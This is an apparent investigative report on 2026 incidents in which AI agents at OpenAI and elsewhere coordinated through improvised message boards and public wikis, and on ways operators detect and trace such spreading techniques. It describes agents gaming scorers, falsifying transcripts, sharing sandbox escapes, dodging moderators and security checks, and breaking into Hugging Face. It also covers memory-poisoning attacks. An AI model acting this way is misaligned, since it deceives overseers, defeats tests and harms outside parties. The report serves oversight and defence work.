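OpenAI wiped the package store on 6 July, which removed the agents' notes but not what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board and reaching the internet through the store. OpenAI reports that agents trained in this period built the new board on 8 July.

OpenAI's review of training records gives some support for a connection between training and the agents' use of the package store as a message board. In rare cases, the research model's agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training had reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this made the message board idea more obvious to them. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose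 sharply.

A habit of looking for other agents probably carried over from May to July, rather than a memory of a particular method. Agents wrote their notes in files in May but in folder names in July. The agent that founded the main July board also seems, from its reasoning, to have discovered the method itself. It created folders to see what they could do, noticed the other agents, and only about seven hours later realised that it could use the folders to ask for help. An agent that remembered the earlier board should have needed less time. Testing a similar model trained without access to the shared store would give stronger evidence. If its agents built a board just as readily, exposure to the May board would not explain the July one.

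Anderson points to a slower route, in which future models learn from text that will almost certainly include descriptions of the incident. He expects the effect to be small, but thinks repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency from one generation of models to the next.

### What the OpenAI records cover

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had the contents of the main July board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A small share of the communication happened elsewhere, including on outside file-sharing services.

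The investigators' remit did not cover the May board, so the only account of how it began is OpenAI's. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the investigators' report, although the investigators say they flagged any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The agents had also tampered with some of the transcripts. The investigators easily recognised the falsified commands they found, but they might have missed a more skilful forgery.

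The largest uncertainty comes from the analysis. No one could read over a thousand transcripts of this length in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it suggested that a malicious change to Hugging Face's code was less worrying because it had been approved on the message board. The counts of messages and agents are fairly reliable, but the classifications of motives are less reliable.

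### Answers on a German wiki

While agents at OpenAI were using the May board, other agents were leaving notes on the public internet. In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published an investigation on a site they named collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by agents on DSEWiki, a German wiki for programmers. The agents described themselves as OpenAI's. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that their task was to look up information online, and that they were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. They found a way to use their read access to write to the wiki.

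*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the timeline. Agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on another, DSEWiki, on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, but resumed briefly on another subject at the start of July.

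The agents mostly shared answers. Their tasks seem to have had a time limit, so an agent could save time by finding an answer on the wiki. Agents also posted ways to get around the limits of their sandbox and, according to the article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, possible ways to impersonate the site's moderators. A sandbox workaround could spread further than an answer because it could help any agent in a similar sandbox, not just one that gets the same question.

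The agents also tried to protect their notes from deletion. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ, which would be deleted last. In the memory systems tested in earlier experiments, software or a model assigned to the job decided what to delete, whereas on the wiki the agents that used the notes tried to preserve them.

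Nobody has explained how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that some earlier agents earned rewards after using the site, and that training may therefore have taught later agents where to look. If so, the model's weights held the wiki's location, which is more specific than the habit OpenAI describes. Alternatively, the agents might have searched for wikis running the same old software and ended up at the same one.

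Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers soon found other sites. Reuters put the number at ten or more, and Fortune (2026) at twelve. Slade Byrd told Fortune that the agents had tried various places and approaches, and that some of the activity happened before or after the period the original report covered. The researchers believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to use the web. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Reuters that the activity on the German wiki was unrelated to the attack. OpenAI has disputed that the wiki activity was hacking, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

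The wiki data is public, so anyone can check it, but it is less complete than the OpenAI records. It contains what the agents posted but not their instructions or private reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know everything the agents did. The posts carry 3,700 different names that agents gave themselves, but the number of agents is unclear because one agent can use several names and several can share one. Edit histories don't record who read a page, so the number of agents that used an answer is also unknown. The researchers found the sites by thinking of software that would allow such edits and looking there. One of them told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

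### A code repository that linked separate tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar case in August 2026. The case occurred during cybersecurity testing and involved another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anderson says one agent pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created on the hosting site GitHub. The law firm Steptoe adds that the agents, most of them running Mythos 5, turned one public repository into what the Institute called a "message board", where they left instructions and files that later agents used.

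Evaluators usually treat test runs as independent. If a later agent can start from an earlier agent's files, its result no longer measures what one agent can do alone, and the model may look more capable over repeated tests because the notes have accumulated. Clearing the sandbox between runs would not prevent this, since the repository is outside the sandbox.

The case also makes it harder to blame the OpenAI incidents entirely on one company's training. Anderson considers the Institute's incident less serious, and suspects that Anthropic trains its agents to cooperate in a similar way. If so, similar training could explain the habit in both companies' models. The incident comes from one institute's tests of mostly one model, so it can't show how often agents do this elsewhere.

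### Secret collusion or open cooperation

People who write about these incidents often say that the agents colluded. Some use the word to mean a secret agreement, while others use it for any cooperation that the people in charge do not want.

The July board doesn't fit the first meaning well. Its messages were heavily abbreviated, but they were in English and in a store that OpenAI controlled. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. The agents altered their transcripts to deceive an automated scorer, and said so plainly in their reasoning. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents had tried to thwart human reviewers.

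However, the agents did conceal some things. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. One described a malicious code change as routine diagnostics. Another considered withholding a method from the board, in case heavy use led someone to fix the flaw. On the German wiki, agents tried to protect their pages from a human moderator. The openness of the July board does not show that the agents would have behaved the same way under observation, because an agent that doesn't expect a person to read its notes has no reason to hide them.

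All of these cases count under the second meaning. Anderson uses the word for agents that cooperate where their developers meant them to work independently. The same behaviour would be good teamwork in a different setting. OpenAI trains agents to share findings, divide up work and help each other, and says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. A developer therefore can't remove the unwanted cooperation by training agents never to cooperate. This does not excuse the agents in July, many of which recognised that they were acting outside their task.

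"Open but unauthorised cooperation" describes the July board better than "secret collusion" does. The distinction matters to operators because agents that cooperate openly write down their techniques where operators can read them, though this may not always be the case. Anderson warns that if cheating still earns rewards, adding a model to watch for it could teach agents to cheat less visibly.

### Were the agents already looking for a way to cheat?

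Anderson argues that agents seldom found the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, and the evidence on the July board fits this well. Its founder and many of the agents that joined had impossible tasks. Those that joined usually found it while trying to misuse the package store. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the board. Anderson adds that such agents may have been easier to influence, because the board helped justify what they were already doing, and that this might also explain why none of them reported it.

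It is unclear from the transcripts how much the board changed these agents, because OpenAI chose them by searching for agents that had come into contact with it. Measuring the board's effect would require comparing them with agents that had equally hard tasks and equal budgets but never found it. Without that comparison, the figure of over 90% describes only how agents behaved once they were on the board. Most of them were probably already inclined to cheat, so the figure is not an estimate of what share of ordinary agents would join an attack if they came across one.

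Selection doesn't explain the timing well, though. The 533 agents had been on the board for hours before the attack, most of them working on other things, and any inclination to cheat would have been there all along. Then, on the morning of 11 July, one agent posted a working method, and within hours hundreds of agents had switched to the same target. They are very unlikely to have all found the same credentials and the same flaw independently in that time. The falsified tool calls followed a similar pattern, with a few isolated successes before an agent posted the code and dozens afterwards.

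The board therefore spread techniques, at least among agents willing to use them. This does not show whether it could also have persuaded agents with solvable tasks and no interest in cheating. To test that, researchers would have to let such agents come across a similar board during ordinary work.

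## Detecting a technique that is spreading

In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw an agent using the package store as a message board, about six weeks before agents built the board from which they attacked Hugging Face. That one sighting did not show how many agents were involved or what they were passing on. To find out, an operator can recheck the scores that agents earn, read their reasoning, have a model review their code, scan their memory entries, or compare many runs.

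### Rechecking scores with a stricter evaluator

A gap between two scores can reveal cheating even if nobody knows how the cheat works. Hu and colleagues scored the same submissions with a lenient evaluator and with a strict one that closed three known loopholes. When they trained models with instructions that listed the loopholes, the pass rate rose on the lenient evaluator but stayed near zero on the strict one. An operator with only the lenient score would have thought the models were learning to program.

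The strict evaluator still passed programs that had stored the expected answers, though new test inputs should catch most of these. Hu and colleagues count a hack as confirmed only if the code also contains a known mechanism, so an operator who adopts their standard will miss any cheat that nobody has listed.

Some agents can change the evaluator itself, because in machine-learning work the script that calculates the score is often in the same folder as the code the agent is editing. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents interfere with that script. The agents ran on two small models and had to improve programs that predicted credit risk, classified images or judged the sentiment of a text. Their instructions asked for a better score and did not suggest tampering. Software recorded changes to the evaluation script and compared the reported score with a reference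 score.

Agents tried to change the evaluation in about half of the runs, and about half of the runs with an unprotected evaluator ended with a compromised score. Atinafu and Cohen then locked the evaluator by calculating the score with a clean copy outside the agent's workspace, and no tampering succeeded. They say this eliminated the attempts, but this kind of lock makes edits useless and doesn't stop an agent from trying them. Locking raised the median running time by about 25% to 31%, partly because the agents triggered more evaluations and checks. For agents that changed nothing, the full set of protections added only about 2%.

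The attempt rate may depend more on the agents' design than on the models. Atinafu and Cohen divided the runs equally between two agent designs, so a rate of one half for both models could mean that agents with one design nearly always edited the evaluator and agents with the other hardly ever did. Their checks raised no false alarms in 960 control runs, but the control agents edited nothing, so it is unclear how often the checks would flag an honest agent with a good reason to change the script.

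Locking the evaluator leaves other routes open. In scripted attacks, it did not stop an agent from training on the held-out test data, so the researchers had to block that separately. But if a fleet's shared memory keeps only passing work, a locked evaluator also keeps failed cheats out of it, so other agents won't find them there.

### What agents write in their reasoning

An agent may write down its plan to cheat before carrying it out, so an operator can look for cheating in its reasoning. To test how often this would work, Hu and colleagues took confirmed hacks from their four trained models and had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the reasoning with the code. Claude classified each hack by whether the reasoning revealed it, left it out or presented it as legitimate.

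The reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly 100% of those by Llama and Gemma, whose reasoning usually didn't mention the hack at all. Even a perfect monitor that saw only the reasoning would have missed these hacks. Nothing in the training rewarded concealment.

The wording of the instructions also affected how often the models openly acknowledged hacks in their reasoning. In the version of the training whose instructions listed the loopholes, the researchers varied what they said about using them. The table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks that the models acknowledged.

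| Model | No opinion on hacking | Hacking forbidden | Hacking forbidden and called misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 4.3 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 |

Forbidding hacks reduced them only modestly, but the smaller Qwen model almost completely stopped acknowledging them. It still recognised the loopholes as hacks in multiple-choice questions, but when the researchers asked it about using a hack itself, it sometimes described the hack as a way to prevent cheating. Gemma remained fairly open, so forbidding hacks doesn't always make reasoning less useful for detecting them. But if an operator forbids cheating and then sees less of it in the agents' reasoning, the cheating may not have fallen as much as it appears.

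The agents in the OpenAI incident ran on much larger models, and they wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer. Before the incident, OpenAI had mostly used its reasoning monitors on internal coding work rather than research runs. It has since extended them to training and evaluations for its most capable models. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

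OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, which is plausible given how openly the agents wrote. But developers who build a monitor after an incident already know what it should have caught, and staff may start to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms about ordinary runs.

### Asking a model to review the code

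A reviewer that reads the code can catch a hack that the reasoning leaves out. Hu and colleagues tested this with programmer agents that worked from the trained Qwen model's plans, which could include instructions to cheat. In one version, each programmer had to check after every attempt whether its code solved the problem or got around the evaluator, and could then submit a revised version. The prompt for this check did not name any loophole. Every model they tested cheated less often after self-review, but most still produced some confirmed hacks. One weakness of self-review is that the model that wrote the hack also decides whether it is acceptable.

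Separate verifiers blocked most of the hacks, but most verifiers accepted more when they could see that the code had passed the lenient evaluator. With that information, they were also generally more likely to accept hacks from commercial models than from open-weight ones. Perhaps the stronger models wrote more convincing code, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

When the researchers sent the verifiers' rejections back to the planner and programmer, the delivered work contained fewer hacks with every verifier, and several verifiers let through none or almost none. But even those strict verifiers rejected some genuine solutions. In a shared memory, rejecting genuine solutions also leaves fewer of them to dilute the hacks.

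Hu and colleagues tested the reviewers on planners and programmers, not on entries in a shared memory. The problem with the pass signal probably applies to those entries too, since many stores keep the evaluator's verdict beside each one. An operator can reduce the risk by hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided.

### Scanning the entries in memory

A scanner can check every entry before another agent uses it, but bad entries may be so rare that most of its alarms are false. Suppose a shared memory holds 100,000 entries, and 100 of them recommend a way to cheat a test. If the scanner catches 90% of the bad entries and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it flags 90 bad entries and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. At five minutes each, a person would need 174 hours to check all 2,088 alarms.

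The share of alarms that are real is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

p is the share of entries that are bad, s is the share of bad entries that the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless entries that it flags. In the example, p is only 0.001, so even a small f produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

If the technique spreads to 10% of the entries, the same scanner raises 10,800 alarms, and 83% of them are real. The alarms are therefore least reliable at the start, when deleting a few entries might still stop the technique from spreading.

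A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the scanner. Suppose the operator reruns the work behind each of the scanner's 2,088 alarms on a stricter evaluator, which confirms 80% of the bad entries and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 72 bad entries and about 100 harmless ones, which one person could check in two days. But if the scanner and the evaluator tend to make the same mistakes, more harmless entries will remain.

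In a working fleet, many of the scanner's false alarms would probably be warnings, because a warning describes the same flaw as the technique. Operators should therefore be careful about deleting flagged entries automatically, since this could remove the warnings and leave a cheat that the scanner missed.

The July message board was much harder to scan than a store of tidy notes. Wijk and colleagues had about 1.2 million entries from it, and at least 87% were fragments of files that agents had split across many entries. The messages were often so abbreviated that the investigators needed the surrounding transcripts to understand them.

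A simple text search could also mislead. The investigators searched for automatic reports from agents that had already submitted their answers and found 351 matches, most of them probably false positives. The wording of a report did not show whether the scorer had triggered it or an agent had done so by accident. Scanning content works better when the software also records which agent wrote each entry and what it was doing at the time.

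### Comparing many runs

In one July transcript, a reader might have seen an agent create an oddly named folder in the package store. In another, they would have seen an agent looking through the folders there. Either action could pass for ordinary troubleshooting. A reader would need both transcripts to see that one agent had asked a question and another had answered it.

Reviewers could often have learned that a board existed by reading the agents' reasoning, since many agents wrote excitedly about finding it. But they could not have learned from one agent's reasoning that about 1,200 agents were using the board, or that hundreds had switched to the same target within a few hours. A reviewer who judged each run separately might also have closed every case as a minor violation.

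In this investigation, searching for a place the agents shared worked much better than searching for particular harmful actions. OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts mainly by searching for signs of the break-in, and that set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later searched for the board's location in the package store and found 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues checked 100 random messages and linked 99 to agents in the final collection.

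The amount of traffic was another clue. The part of the store that held the board also contained about 18.8 million entries that were not messages. On an initial inspection, the investigators judged that fewer than 5% of these came from ordinary use of the store. A simple comparison with normal traffic could have raised an alarm without anyone reading the messages.

An operator can look for changes in how often agents do something. Suppose 2% of ordinary runs write an unexpected file to a shared store. In a day with 1,000 independent runs, about 20 would do so, and the number would rarely exceed 35 by chance. If 60 do so, the operator should find out why, even if each transcript looks harmless.

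Agents can use the same technique without having learned it from each other. A broken download server might lead many agents to try the same alternative, and copies of one model often make the same choice without communicating, as Anthropic's game-building agents did. The evidence that a technique has spread is stronger if it becomes common soon after a shared-memory entry describing it appears, especially among agents that have read the entry.

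Operators need to track the severity of unauthorised communication as well as the total amount. During OpenAI's training run, a monitor that counted all cases together would have missed the rise in serious ones.

### How OpenAI came to detect the incident

The first note on the original message board dates from 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

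On 27 June, a security tool flagged something in the research environment checking which network ports were open. The staff who responded traced this to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

The agents' heavy traffic made the store fail late on 4 July, and another alert followed the next day. This time, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the store offline, fixed the weakness and removed the shared login from new research runs. But the incident response leaders still did not see why the message board mattered, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

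Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity connected to the package store. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had saved with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, which connected the two investigations.

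The alert on 19 July came 68 days after the first note and six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Staff had already seen agents using the store as a message board in both May and June, but OpenAI had no rule for deciding when communication between agents was serious enough to stop a run. OpenAI says it is now writing such rules, which will cover unauthorised coordination between agents.

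The alerts in June and July also came from tools that look for network scans, failures and unusual account activity. Posting to the May board set off no such alarm, because agents used a login that OpenAI had given them. Tools designed to catch break-ins can miss a technique that agents are sharing until one of them uses it to break into something.

Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. Staff who respond to alerts also see many that lead nowhere, and those don't get long reports. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The June decision is the hardest to defend, because by then the responders had connected the network activity to the message board.

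### What the later review cost

Wijk and colleagues spent six days analysing about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and the analysis cost roughly $300 per transcript, not counting the investigators' time. At that rate, reviewing 20,000 similar runs would cost about $6 million, so an operator would need a cheaper way to choose which runs to review closely.

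The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that served as analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, but they overlooked data and invented differences between sets of transcripts. One sweep for deception also missed the falsified tool calls. A later sweep specifically for tampering found them in 96 transcripts but missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that had founded the main board.

Other sweeps had similar problems. One analyst searched for anything interesting, and many of its claims did not hold up. A classifier could not reliably distinguish two kinds of cheating project, so the investigators merged them. The sweep for ways agents communicated missed one that a sweep for deleted messages found.

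Checks against known facts were more reassuring. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so an analyst had to reconstruct them. OpenAI supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the reconstructed times were within a few minutes of these. An operator could test its AI reviewers similarly by including some transcripts for which people already know the right answers.

Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but the team had only six days. AI reviewers are therefore useful for finding passages that people should read, but their counts of particular behaviours need checking.

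### Whether to ban communication

Agents that can't exchange messages can't use them to pass on techniques. In tests that need independent results, an operator has little reason to give agents a store where they can leave notes for each other. OpenAI eventually disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for communication and removed the package store from the research environment.

A partial block may only move the communication elsewhere. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, and within two days agents were exchanging messages through the new one. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had used other parts of the store and outside services. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the store in July took place on the main board. If agents had spread their messages more evenly across several services, investigators would have found it much harder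 to reconstruct events.

Telling agents not to communicate is easier than blocking communication, but it could make the evidence less reliable. When Hu and colleagues forbade hacks, some of their models acknowledged hacks less often. The team also cites earlier studies which found that penalising models for revealing hacks can lead them to obscure what they are doing. None of these experiments tested a ban on communication, so they are only a reason for caution.

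Many fleets also need to communicate to divide up their work. For them, an official channel with a complete log is probably better than a general ban on communication. The operator could block other shared places where agents can write, and treat any attempt to use one as a warning. OpenAI's agents had no official channel in the July tests, so it is unclear whether agents would keep to one.

Before an operator closes a channel, it should save a copy of the contents. OpenAI preserved the old store's data on 5 July before bringing a clean store online, so it could take the notes away from the agents without destroying the record of what they had shared.

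## Tracing where a memory entry came from

An operator who finds a cheat in a shared memory also has to find the entries that agents based on it and the finished work that relied on it. Both searches depend on provenance, the record of where an entry came from, what its writer based it on and who has used it.

### What the record needs

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general model for such records. It describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a document. An activity is something that happened and used or produced entities. An agent, in this model, is anyone or anything that bears responsibility, such as a person, a company or a program. Dublin Core, another standards group, lists genomics and journalism among the model's uses.

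In a provenance record for a fleet of AI agents, a memory entry is an entity, and the run in which an agent wrote it is an activity. If a summary draws on three older notes, the record links the summary to each of them. To trace a cheat, an operator needs at least seven pieces of information about every entry.

| Item | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Writer | Find other entries by the same agent |
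| Run | Read the transcript behind the entry |
| Task | See what the writer was trying to get past the check |
| Parent entries | Follow a technique back to its source and forward to its copies |
| Evaluator that approved it | Find everything else that passed the same faulty test |
| Later edits | See when a technique entered or left the text |
| Every retrieval | List the finished work that may have relied on the entry |

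The software should fill in these items, because an agent's own account can be wrong. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) documents memory updates in which a model treated an agent's own action as approval for that action. The software should also store each edit as a new version. Otherwise, two agents that keep revising their notes based on each other's will produce a loop in which each note is the other's parent.

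Few systems record all of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that 153 of 435 works cover provenance, mostly as fixed logs rather than as links an operator could use to delete or undo entries. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) comes closer. Each entry carries its writer, time, parents, a digital signature, and hashes of the source data and the prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which changes if the text does. The record has no field for the evaluator or for later retrievals, so an operator tracing cheats would have to add both. An author's name and a specialist's approval were enough for Xerox's Eureka, but people could ask that author what had happened.

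### One cheat across six entries

In a version of the postcode case, agent A finds on Monday that the faulty test accepts an empty answer, and saves a note about it. That night, the memory software summarises the day's notes. Agent B, which has seen none of this, saves a useful tip about straightening scanned images. On Tuesday, the software merges the summary and the tip into a guide, and agents C, D and E each retrieve it.

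Agent C submits an empty answer for return addresses, passes, and saves a note about it. Agent D ignores the empty answer, straightens its images, and notes that this also helps with street names. Agent E submits an empty answer and saves nothing.

| Entry | Contents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original note | The postcode test accepts an empty answer | None |
| 2. Monday summary | The day's lessons, including the empty answer | 1 |
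| 3. Scanning tip | Straighten the image before reading it | None |
| 4. Guide | The empty answer and the scanning tip | 2 and 3 |
| 5. C's note | An empty answer also passes for return addresses | 4 |
| 6. D's note | Straightening also helps with street names | 4 |

If the operator deletes only the original note, the technique survives in the summary, the guide and C's note. Searching the store for "postcode" might miss C's note, which is about return addresses. A more reliable method is to list every entry that has the original note as a parent, then every entry that has one of those as a parent, and so on until the list stops growing. This finds the summary, the guide, C's note and D's note. It leaves out the scanning tip, which contributed to the guide but wasn't based on the cheat.

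The operator should withdraw the original note and its four descendants together, so that no agent retrieves one while a person is reviewing the others. The operator can then restore D's note, because it contains only sound advice. The software can write a new guide from the scanning tip alone.

Four pieces of finished work need rechecking with a test that rejects empty answers. Agent A's work passed by cheating, and agents C, D and E all retrieved the guide. D's work will turn out to be sound. E's work is the easiest to miss because E left no entry in the store, so only the retrieval log connects it to the cheat.

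### How far a deletion has to reach

In the example, a person could read all six entries. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measured what survives deletion in larger memories. The study was about private information, but a cheat can survive in the same way. The researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write summaries and extract facts from them. They then encrypted each message separately and destroyed the keys to those containing secrets. The model's notes still revealed 67 of the 71 secrets, 60 of them exactly.

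The researchers found that mem0, an open-source memory program, copies the text of deleted entries into a history file. In one test, mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, but six secrets remained in that file.

Their own system, LinEra, makes an entry's descendants unreadable without having to find them, because each derived entry's encryption key depends on its parents' keys. For the guide in the example, the key would be:

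key(guide) = H(key(summary), key(scanning tip), secret(guide))

H is a function that turns its inputs into a new key. The summary's key depends in turn on the original note's. If the operator destroys the original note's key, nobody can work out the keys to the summary, the guide or the notes based on it, even for copies in old backups, but the scanning tip stays readable.

This works only if the software recorded the right parents. Ameur and colleagues compared a broad rule, which counts everything in the model's prompt as a parent, with a narrow one, which counts only the three items closest in meaning to the new entry. In a run with a small model and 35 secrets, the broad rule left no secret recoverable but erased 526 items. The narrow rule erased only 56, but the subjects of three secrets remained readable. With a larger model, the narrow rule missed 13 of 71.

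The broad rule erases more when the model reads a lot before it writes. If an operator erases a random share p of the original messages, an entry that draws on f of them survives with a probability of about:

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are erased, an entry based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment with the larger model, erasing 1% of messages removed 73.0% of derived entries when the model summarised whole sessions with older summaries in view, but only 3.8% when it wrote entries from four messages at a time.

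Software can rebuild much of what an erasure removes. After the 1% erasure, the score for answering questions from the session summaries fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100, although the surviving messages could answer every question. The model then rewrote the summaries of the 169 affected sessions in 19 minutes, and the score rose to 27.9.

An operator dealing with a cheat can be less drastic than a company that has promised to forget a door code. The operator can use the broad rule to list suspect entries, withdraw them all, and restore those that pass a check. It should keep all keys until the investigation is over, because destroying them would also destroy the evidence.

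### How a document loses its origin

Tracing can't begin if the store never recorded where an entry came from. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Misattribution Gap* how an outsider could exploit this. They built a system in which three agents shared one store as they gathered data, analysed it and wrote reports. They then uploaded documents that read like company policy but led agents to include prohibited data, such as customer numbers.

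The store saved each document without recording that it came from outside. In later sessions, agents retrieved it along with genuine policies and followed it. The software then saved the agents' reports to the same store, so the prohibited practice also appeared in the fleet's own records. Ahad and colleagues call this the trust laundering chain. Of the 65 documents that met their criteria, agents cited 59 in their reasoning as authority for their actions.

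Safety classifiers, models that flag harmful text, mostly missed the documents. The paper's abstract states that four classifiers made no detections at 510 checkpoints, but its detailed results include some detections. AprielGuard, which its developer trained to recognise poisoned memory, flagged nothing at 508 checkpoints, and Granite Guardian also flagged nothing. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports. WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the documents at upload.

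The abstract also overstates how consistently investigators' tools attributed failures to the model. The researchers used three automated methods to diagnose 64 failures that a planted document had caused. One method attributed all 64 to the model, as the abstract reports. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. None of them was much use to an operator.

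Operators who misdiagnose a problem can end up fixing the wrong thing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that they may retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory. If agents found a cheat themselves, an operator could also make the opposite mistake by deleting the note but continuing to use a model that will soon find the flaw again.

Without parent links, an operator can look for the cause by removing entries one at a time and rerunning the task until the failure stops. Ahad and colleagues found the planted document this way in 21 of the 24 cases where the failure could be reproduced, and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. A cheat that had already spread would be harder to find. In the postcode example, removing the original note would not stop the failure while the guide still contained the technique.

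### Labels that survive a summary

A label showing that a document came from outside helps only if it stays attached to the document. Ahad and colleagues tested an existing protection, FIDES, which tracks untrusted text within a session. It lost the label between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. When they stored the label with the document and removed certain instructions from outside documents on retrieval, they blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. They acknowledge that a document can still lose its label when an agent summarizes it, because the software treats text written by the fleet's own agents as internal.

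MemLineage passes distrust from each memory entry to the entries derived from it. It blocks a sensitive action, such as a payment, if the entry behind the action descends from an outside source through strong links. In scripted tests, this stopped all three kinds of attack that Ouyang and Hou tried. Digital signatures alone stopped only one, partly because an agent that summarises harmful material signs the summary as its own.

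Long chains are harder to follow if the software has to estimate how much each parent contributed. Ouyang and Hou simulated estimates that began at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each further step. By the fifth step the estimate is about 0.22, so software using a cut-off of 0.30, which works for one step, would miss the connection.

Neither kind of label would necessarily stop an emergent cheat, because the note describing it may have no outside source. The operator could still follow the parent links to find later notes derived from that note.

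Showing labels to the agents may not help much. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents followed confidently worded memories whatever their source, and ignored a label attached to them. Provenance is therefore probably more useful to an operator investigating a cheat than to an agent deciding whether to use one. The paper recommends that the software preserve the original degree of doubt when it writes an entry.

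### Finding the writers and readers on OpenAI's board

Investigators of the July message board had to work out afterwards where its messages came from. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages, and their AI analyst matched 93 to the exact command that posted them and six more to a likely writer. Some transcripts ended too early, and resets had erased parts of others. One agent reasoned about seeing messages under its name that it did not remember sending.

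This worked because the investigators had nearly all the transcripts by then. With the first set of transcripts alone, OpenAI could trace only 25% of roughly 300 messages about the attack on Hugging Face to a writer. A more detailed search also helped. For one group of 15 messages, the investigators' first search found three writers, and OpenAI's more thorough search found six.

Readers were harder to identify. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through each transcript in sections and pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. It counted a message as read only if the agent had done something with it. Matching the two lists produced a database of about 110,000 apparent messages. That count is too high, probably because it included posts that had failed. The database was good enough to follow the main projects, but it was not a full list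 of who had seen each technique.

A log of every request to the store could have shown that an agent received the messages, but not which one changed what it did. The messages were folder names, and an agent that asked for a list of folders received all of them at once. By the evening of 9 July, that list was already 14 MB long. When a memory returns only a few entries per search, a log leaves far fewer entries that could have influenced the agent.

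### Shared logins and borrowed names

Many of OpenAI's agents shared a login until early July, so the login could show that an agent wrote an entry, but not which agent. OpenAI lists poor attribution among the risks that its network controls were supposed to address. Removing the shared login did not give every agent its own identity, because by 9 July agents were obtaining anonymous access tokens that lasted a year.

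The names the agents gave themselves helped somewhat to trace entries. The investigators were unsure at first whether a name always belonged to the same agent, and tracing showed that it usually did. But any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action.

Agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys that day. At least 19 published a key, and together they signed 429 messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nothing connected the key to a particular run. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

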